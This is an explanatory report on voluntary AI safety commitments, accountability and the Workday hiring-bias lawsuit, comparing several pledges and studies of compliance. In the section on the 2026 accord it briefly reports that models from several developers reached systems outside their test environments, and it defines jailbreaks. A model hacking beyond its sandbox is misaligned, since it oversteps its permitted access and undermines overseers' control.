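# Voluntary commitments, awards and investor pressure in responsible AI, and who answers for harm

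## Background: promises, reputation, money and law

Responsible AI is a general term for building and using artificial intelligence in ways that do not harm the people it affects. Laws require some of this conduct, and how much varies by country and industry. Companies also face other pressures. Critics can compare their conduct with their public promises. Prizes, certificates and rankings from outside bodies affect their reputations. Shareholders and customers can take their money elsewhere. These pressures fall on the companies that build AI systems and on the employers, hospitals, banks and public bodies that use them.

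### Software that screens job applicants

Hiring is an everyday setting where most of these pressures apply. Workday, a US company, sells personnel software to employers. Some of its features use AI to compare a résumé with a job posting or to measure how well an application fits a vacancy. The employer's recruiters see the results, but applicants may not know whether software scored their applications.

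Workday has said a good deal in public about how it builds these products. In 2024 it joined the EU AI Pact, a scheme in which companies promise the European Commission that they will prepare early for the EU's AI Act. Workday describes this step on its blog, along with the responsible AI programme it has run since 2022. In June 2025 it announced two outside assessments that it had sought voluntarily. Schellman certified it to ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Coalfire attested that Workday's AI programme follows the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Workday (2025) said the assessments were meant to give customers confidence in its development practices.

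Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. He says they all rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Under the legal theory explained in *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), a vendor that takes over part of the hiring work may itself be liable, because US anti-discrimination statutes cover "any agent" of an employer as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of disparate impact continue. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent. Lin was concerned that companies could otherwise escape liability by handing hiring decisions to someone else, or to AI, according to the law firm Cooley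 (*California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of applicants nationwide. This was a preliminary step with a low bar, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). It let other applicants learn of the suit and join, and more than 15,000 did. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Workday argues that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each customer switches on and configures the AI features, and that recruiters decide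 whom to reject. It also says that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. Workday denies that the tools discriminate, and told HR Dive (2026) that they are not trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software treated anyone unlawfully.

Workday made its pledge to the European Commission and obtained its certificates for its customers, and neither was a promise to applicants. The ISO certificate covers how a company manages AI overall, so a company could hold it even while one employer's setup of a single feature wrongly rejects people. Workday's blog comes closer to applicants' concerns when it describes a design that requires human decisions at critical points so that "people remain accountable". In hiring, though, those people work for the employer, so an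 applicant may find that the employer points to the vendor's score and the vendor points to the employer's decision.

### The actors and what they can do

Most disputes about AI involve the same kinds of parties, whatever the industry. One organisation can have two roles, as when a bank builds and uses its own lending model.

| Actor | In the hiring case | What it can do to a company |
|---|---|---|
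| Developer, which builds the AI system | Workday | Restrict customers' use by contract; change or withdraw a feature |
| Deployer, which puts the system to use | The employer | Switch features off, audit the results, end the contract |
| User, who works with the system | The recruiter | Override a recommendation; report errors |
| Affected person | The applicant | Complain, go to the press, sue |
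| Auditor, which checks against a standard | Schellman, Coalfire | Refuse or withdraw a certificate |
| Investor | Workday's shareholders | Sell shares, question managers, put a proposal to a vote |
| Regulator | A federal, state or city agency | Make rules, investigate, seek penalties |

Courts can do more than any of these actors, but only after somebody brings a case.

The employer seems best placed to prevent a wrongful rejection. It can end the contract, reconfigure the software, audit its outputs and overrule individual decisions, and Chang argues from these powers that the vendor works under the employer's control. But Chang concedes that the employer cannot inspect the vendor's proprietary decision rules or supervise them as they run. An employer can therefore check the results for bias more easily than it can find the cause. The contract may also include an indemnity clause, a promise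 by one company to cover the other's losses, which settles in advance which of them pays if an applicant wins a claim.

Applicants have the strongest reason to act but the least information. According to Workday's filing, the data that Mobley's side had obtained from the company still contained no ages after three years of litigation, so the plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age. Few people who lose one job opportunity could take a case that far alone, so whether thousands may sue together matters greatly to both sides.

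Regulators' willingness to act can change when the government does. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, supported Mobley's theory in an April 2024 brief. In January 2025, after the change of administration, it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The statutes did not change, so private plaintiffs can still sue under them. California moved in the opposite direction. Its October 2025 rules, which Chang discusses alongside the federal case, define an employer's "agent" to include anyone who carries out a traditional hiring function for the employer, even through an automated system.

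### Norms, self-regulation, soft law and regulation

A responsible AI norm is an industry's shared expectation about how to build or use AI, whether or not a law requires it. For example, many people in hiring would say that a person should look at an application before a rejection goes out. When a company chooses to promise publicly that it will follow such a norm, it makes a voluntary commitment.

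In self-regulation, an industry writes rules and applies them to itself. Soft law consists of codes, principles and declarations that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can directly enforce. Governments and international bodies write much of it. For example, NIST, a US government body, wrote a risk framework that companies can choose whether to follow. Enforceable regulation consists of rules that a public authority makes under a law and can impose on companies without their agreement. For example, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, require notice of AI use in employment and prohibit its discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

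A rule's legal status alone is a poor guide to how much it constrains a company. A binding rule can be weak in practice. New York City has a department to enforce Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools, but in December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that enforcement "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. A non-binding interpretation can also influence a court. When Judge Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims over age, she found the EEOC's long-standing reading of the statute persuasive, though she did not have to follow it.

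### Accountability as a relation

A distinction from the study of government helps to compare a pledge, a prize, a shareholder vote and a statute. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, explains that "accountability" can mean either a virtue we praise in an organisation or a mechanism through which someone can hold it to account. Corporate statements about responsible AI tend to use the word in the first sense, but a rejected applicant needs the mechanism.

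Bovens had worked out the mechanism in detail in 2007, in an article on the European Union. Accountability, for Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever receives the account: a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These clauses give a test in three parts:

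- **Information.** The actor must explain its conduct to a particular forum. Publishing documents for the world at large helps, but Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because it need not lead anyone in particular to examine them.
- **Judgement.** The forum can question the account and decide whether the conduct was acceptable.
- **Consequences.** Something may happen to the actor as a result. It can be formal, such as a fine or damages, or informal, such as bad publicity. Another body may impose it, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

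Scholars disagree about whether the last part, the possibility of sanctions, belongs in the definition. Some would call an actor accountable if it only had to report and answer questions. Bovens includes possible sanctions, even if none are imposed, because he argues that they distinguish being held to account from merely supplying information.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies Bovens's account to AI but divides it slightly differently, into information, debate and judgment, with consequences included under judgment. Two of the cases show how much accountability can differ between industries. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer withholds much of the information as trade secrets, and when the tool errs, neither the developer nor the court system has to justify itself before any regular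 forum. Some jurisdictions have restricted or dropped such tools after criticism, so there are sometimes consequences. Rost rates accountability for COMPAS as "strained". Medical devices that use AI get the top rating, "strong". Their makers must submit evidence to the US Food and Drug Administration before sale, its advisory committees provide a place for debate, and the agency can order recalls or withdraw permission to sell. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, as Rost acknowledges, but the contrast illustrates the role of institutions. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that could technically be audited, but no institution requires an audit.

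On the same test, Workday's certificates do reasonably well on information and judgement, since the assessors examined the company's documents and reached a view. The consequence of failing would have been modest, because the company would only have gone without a certificate that it was free not to seek. The applicants had no part in the assessment. Mobley's lawsuit provides a forum with all three powers, but by the hearing in March 2027 the case will have lasted four years without a ruling on whether anyone suffered discrimination.

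Bovens also describes two problems that apply to companies. In the problem of many eyes, several forums may judge the same actor by different criteria. An assessor looks at Workday's management system, an investor at its financial risk and a court at its legal duties, so a good result with one is little evidence of how the others will judge the company. In the problem of many hands, so many people or organisations contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. This can create an accountability gap, a harm for which nobody can make any person or organisation explain, pay or change course.

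### From principles to pledges

Before 2023, most efforts to guide AI without laws took the form of ethics principles. Google published a set in June 2018. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for governments and companies in May 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in November 2021. In 2023 governments began to ask named companies for specific promises. On 21 July that year the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien thought the commitments significant but found it unclear how much force they would have without new legislation.

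More pledges followed at international summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in 2026. During 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of their most capable models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. On 29 September 2026, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments.

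## What a voluntary commitment binds a company to

Judging whether a company kept a promise about AI requires first working out what it promised, which takes some care. Since 2023, companies have signed several texts called commitments. A few lines in them specify an action and a date, but many more only state a general aim.

### The seven parts of a commitment

An invented example comes close to a complete promise. A company that sells chatbots to schools announces: "By 31 March, an outside laboratory will test every chatbot we sell to schools. We will publish its reports in full and withdraw any product that fails." In April a parent or a journalist could find out whether the company had done this, because the announcement answers six of these seven questions:

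1. Who promises? One named company.
2. What act? Arranging the tests, publishing the reports and withdrawing failures.
3. Which systems? Every chatbot the company sells to schools, but none that it sells to offices.
4. By when? 31 March.
5. What evidence will show it? The laboratory's reports.
6. Who checks? The laboratory.
7. What follows a breach? There is no answer. A chatbot that fails its test comes off the market, but nothing happens to a company that never arranges the tests.

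What counts as a breach depends on who made the promise, what they promised to do, which systems it covers and the date. The evidence, the checker and the consequence determine whether anyone will find out about a breach and whether the company will suffer for it. These three correspond to the information, judgement and consequences in Bovens's account of accountability.

A voluntary commitment can be hard to hold a company to if even one detail, such as a deadline, is missing. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Because they had not agreed on a date, outsiders could not easily tell whether the three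 were delaying or refusing.

### Aspirations, policies and contracts

Lists of voluntary commitments often include aspirations, which state a goal but no particular act, so nobody can show when a company fell short. In 2023, for example, companies promised the White House that they would develop AI "to help address society's greatest challenges", such as preventing cancer and limiting climate change. A company with one medical product could say it had kept this promise, even though it would probably have built the product anyway.

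A company policy is a rule that a company sets for itself and can change without anyone else's agreement. Many developers have policies on the risks of their most capable models, but publishing a policy does not necessarily make it a commitment. A company that promised to keep a particular rule breaks its promise if it drops the rule, while one that promised only to have a policy can loosen the rule without breaking its promise.

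In a contract, each party gives the other something, neither can change the terms alone, and either can go to court if the other fails to deliver. Workday has contracts with the employers that use its software, but job applicants are not parties to them. A voluntary commitment usually has no second party who can sue over a breach or block a change, although a public promise can become legally enforceable in other ways, such as through consumer protection law.

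### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven developers signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined in September. The White House listed eight promises. The companies would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers;
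- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model;
- help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or other ways to show that AI made a piece of content;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on risks to society, including bias;
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

A scope clause limits the promises on this list that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) pointed out that the promises about models would therefore apply only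 to the next generation. The promise to test models before release, for example, did not cover any model the public could already use when the seven companies signed.

The commitments focused on the newest models because people understand their abilities least. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, considered these models an important category to regulate, but noted that the commitments seemed to leave out systems narrower than GPT-4. Software that scores job applications, such as Workday's, is one example.

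The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means as of July 2023, almost every leading model released since then is covered. If the frontier moves as models improve, a company could avoid being covered by always releasing models slightly weaker than its strongest rival's. The named examples support the fixed date, but the other reading remains possible.

The commitments have no deadlines. Companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". OpenAI, one of the signatories, also published this wording in its own name in *Moving AI governance forward*. The text does not specify whose regulations would count, so a company could argue that the EU's AI Act or California's later law on transparency in frontier AI ended the commitments. The White House had called them "an important bridge to government action". The administration that obtained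 them left office in January 2025, and their web page is now archived as historical material.

### Canada's code for companies that run AI systems

Most of these promises come from developers. In September 2023, Canada's industry ministry published a broader voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI. It has separate measures for developers and for "managers", meaning companies that, much like deployers, put a system into operation, control access to it and monitor how it runs. The telecoms company Telus was among the first to sign.

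Developers and managers both promise to assess foreseeable harms and take proportionate steps against them. Managers also promise to watch for harmful effects once a system is running, and to tell the developer or restrict the system's use when they find any. If customers might mistake a system for a human, the manager must label it clearly as AI. A bank with a chatbot on its website could follow these measures without knowing how the developer trained the model.

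The code has gaps similar to those in the White House text. It sets no dates and assigns nobody to check whether signatories kept their promises. It covers generative AI, so a tool that only ranks applicants would probably fall outside it. The government meant the code to serve until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that bill lapsed in January 2025.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

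The UK and South Korean governments obtained the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government announced 16 signatories, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, so the list was far more international than the White House's. The number of signatories had reached 20 by February 2025, when the UK government last updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

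AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups the promises under three outcomes: companies would manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about their approach. The most specific promise was that each company would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had met that deadline.

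Under the most demanding promise, each company's framework sets thresholds for the levels of risk it would consider intolerable. The company promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the model's risk below them. Few companies in any industry promise to give up a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and one that sets them very high or describes them vaguely may never have to stop.

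Outside checking is optional. Companies promised to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by explaining that none do. The text also sets no penalty for breaking the commitments. When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

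### The 2026 accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Some reports use its other title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, and it contains four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

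1. Run internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
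4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors oversee the work and receive the reports.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The emphasis on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

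President Trump signed the accord alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed on it, but neither company signed it, although both had signed the 2023 commitments.

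Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to reporting compiled by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Huang helped win support for it. The people making the promise had therefore largely chosen its terms, and some of those terms were not new. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. Zuckerberg defended the accord as "a start" and something the whole industry could agree to. A shared minimum has some value even if it mostly describes existing practice, because a company that later drops the practice breaks a commitment it signed.

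#### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that a company that broke it would be doing wrong but not breaking a law. Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no official announced a way to enforce the accord. The accord's text allows that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

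Reactions depended on how much people trusted the companies. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

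Moral pressure works better when somebody is watching, and the government did follow up. On 4 October Trump announced that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead a task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 15 October the task force adopted a charter and began 120 days of work, which will end in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of the three subjects is "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Even without a formal penalty, a company faces pressure because a president's displeasure can cost it money. But this pressure lasts only as long as the president's interest, and companies cannot know in advance what will displease the president.

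#### The dates agreed on 3 December

The accord had no timetable until the task force met the six companies on 3 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

| Step | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety monitoring team inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
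| Make public a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to review how well it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord much easier to check. In January 2027 a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted.

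Hiring an auditor only starts an audit, and as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing an engagement letter on 30 December and still have no findings a year later. The roadmap also allows delay, since a company can meet the December date by announcing later dates.

The accord also leaves the standard of the audit open. The auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do, so weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The minimum standards due in January might help, but the White House described them as "internal", which suggests that each company may write its own. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the accord includes no promise to publish them. The company also pays the auditor, which may limit the auditor's independence.

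The commitment on board meetings is the most softly worded. Each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by 31 January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that tried to arrange the meeting and failed would still have kept this commitment. This is odd, because a board meeting is among the easiest things on the list to arrange.

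### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Sources differ on who signed it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six of those countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the 2026 accord.

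The verbs in the text vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, when no customer would notice a problem. They only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards from a model. They also "recognize the importance" of monitoring and of protecting their own researchers, which does not commit them to do either.

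Under the commitment on outside testing, developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories' promise of "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards is more firmly worded, but it covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it adds little in a country that has no such standards.

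Macron defended the declaration by saying that AI is advancing quickly and poses "real risks to our collective security". He said he had obtained commitments on independent evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents and the responsibility of developers. The signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone, and present the text as a foundation for further cooperation. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also noted that it sets no shared risk limits.

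CeSIA's criticism is fair, because the signatories wrote of the "urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" but gave no date for any of them. Macron also has a point, because the shutdown promise is for a definite act and applies before release, and the governments made promises too, including one to offer whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns.

### The five texts compared

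| | White House, 2023 | Canada's code, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | 2026 accord | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Seven developers, then eight more | Companies that develop or run generative AI | 16 companies, later 20 | Six US companies | Nine or ten companies, and several governments |
| What act | Eight promises, including tests before release | Assess harms, monitor use, label AI | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks stay above thresholds | Internal controls, internal team, external auditor, board committee | Disclose risks, build shutdown mechanisms, support outside evaluation |
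| Which systems | For promises about models, only those stronger than the 2023 frontier | Advanced generative AI | Frontier models | Frontier models | Frontier models |
| By when | No date; lasts until regulation | No date; meant to last until a law | February 2025 for the framework | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No date |
| What evidence | Public reports on each system | Some published information on public systems | The framework itself | A public roadmap; audit reports to the board | Non-sensitive evaluation findings |
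| Who checks | Experts test systems; nobody checks the promises | Nobody named for the code as a whole | Outsiders, "if at all" | An auditor that the company hires | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |
| What follows a breach | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty |

The bottom row is the same for every text, so the texts differ mainly in how easily an outsider could establish a breach. This is easiest for the Seoul framework and the December dates, because in both cases a company promised to produce something specific by a certain day.

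### Can a company break a promise to act "where appropriate"?

Suppose a developer that signed the Paris Call releases a new model and turns away every outside evaluator, saying that testing was not appropriate because the model is only a small update. This may well be true. To show otherwise, a critic would need to know what the model can do, which the evaluation would have revealed.

Suppose a developer's own published report rates its model as highly dangerous in the hands of hackers, and the developer still refuses all evaluators for a year. It is hard to read "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" in a way that would excuse this. So a company can break the promise, but only by behaving badly in an obvious way. A critic's evidence would also have to come largely from the company, so a developer that publishes little about its risks is safer from the accusation than one that publishes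 a lot. This wrongly rewards developers for publishing less.

A vaguely worded rule can still be useful. The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, and a driver can break that rule because judges decide, case by case, what was reasonable. Under the Paris Call, each company decides for itself what is appropriate, and nobody has the authority to overrule it.

The phrase "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" may weaken the commitment more, because a developer that admits no outside evaluators could argue that continuing to admit none is consistent with its existing practice. The shutdown promise is limited to operations "within their control", which is a much more reasonable qualification. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run copies on their own computers that the developer cannot switch off.

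Companies have some good reasons to want flexibility. A rigid rule could force them to commission a full evaluation for every minor update, or to show dangerous biological information to unvetted evaluators. The signatories also range from OpenAI to Synthesia, which makes AI video, so one detailed rule would suit them badly. But each company could write its own rule, announcing in advance that it considers outside evaluation appropriate for every model above a stated level of capability, much as the Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. If it then refused evaluators for a model above that level, anyone could see that it had broken its promise.

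## Whether companies keep their commitments

Checking a commitment means asking whether the company did what it promised, whether outsiders can tell, and whether it would have done the same without promising. The last two questions matter because a company can keep a promise where outsiders can't see it, or keep one that didn't change its plans.

A company can do what it promised for reasons other than the promise. At the Seoul summit, OpenAI promised to publish a safety framework, and its framework is public. But OpenAI published the first version in December 2023, five months before the summit, so the Seoul promise did not cause it. At most, the promise made the framework harder to withdraw.

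Research on AI pledges mostly shows what companies have disclosed. To find out whether a pledge made a difference, researchers need to compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, which is difficult because nearly every large Western developer has signed something. Economists have made this comparison in the chemical industry, and their results give reason for caution about treating a kept promise as evidence that the pledge worked.

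### The White House commitments, scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the White House text, for a total of 480 judgements. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had met. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

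Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The averages for the individual promises varied even more:

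| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed tests in every risk area the text lists |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 joined a forum, but only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Help outsiders report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
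| Show that AI made a piece of content | 92% | Companies that make no audio or images got full marks by default |
| Report publicly on systems | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

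Wang and colleagues give the average score for model weights as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which is among the eleven companies that scored zero in their text but has full marks in their score table. Either figure is the lowest average of the eight.

### Why a zero may mean silence

One of the indicators on model weights is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model. Anthropic earned the point because its published safety policy indicates that it has one. Adobe scored zero, with the note "No relevant evidence found". Amazon also scored zero, because the researchers found nothing that applied specifically to its Nova models.

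Adobe may have no such programme, or it may have a good one that its security staff prefer not to describe because the details could help a thief. Its score would be the same either way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only the promise on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A zero is therefore evidence that outsiders cannot confirm the company kept its promise, but only weak evidence that the company broke it.

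A point can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's policy shows that a programme exists, but the White House text specified a "robust" one, and readers cannot tell from the policy whether it is. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some child exploitation from being detected. The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that conflicted with the commitment.

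Companies describe their own compliance even more generously. Meta says it kept its promise to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that, because the promise was to share information with governments and other companies beyond what is already public. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken, though the page gives only Anthropic's view of whether those steps are enough.

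The vague wording also lets companies comply with little effort. A year after the first signatures, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks developers' safety work, concluded that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, he gave the example of bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bug bounties, but none of them paid for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards and are among the flaws that matter most in a chatbot.

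The seven companies that signed the pledge in July 2023 scored an average of 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. This gap may mean that signing itself did not drive behaviour, since two months should not have made so large a difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but this seems to be weak evidence that the pledge mattered, since a company with a new model to sell would do that anyway.

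### What happened to the Seoul commitments

Signatories of the Seoul commitments had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. In November 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, still had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, names six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

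Some of the twelve companies that published frameworks did so late. xAI released a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months later. Three of the twelve, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had frameworks before the Seoul summit. The Seoul promise could have led the other nine to publish theirs, including some companies that get much less attention from critics, such as Naver in Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. This is probably the best evidence that any of the AI pledges led companies to do something new, although new laws in Europe and California were starting to push in the same direction.

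The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a newer follow-up, covers the content of the frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the index, which was published in July with evidence up to 3 June. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and the experts were still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had expanded their frameworks, but these sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

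The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The promise to pause is the most demanding one in these documents, and it has become weaker since 2024 even though the documents have grown longer.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights openly. Those are good reasons to be careful with the grades, which involve a lot of judgement. The retreat from pledges to pause is less a matter of opinion, because readers can compare the old and new policies, and Anthropic has explained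 its own change at length.

### Disputes over what a promise covers

In several disputes, critics and the company largely agree about what the company did. They disagree about whether the promise applied.

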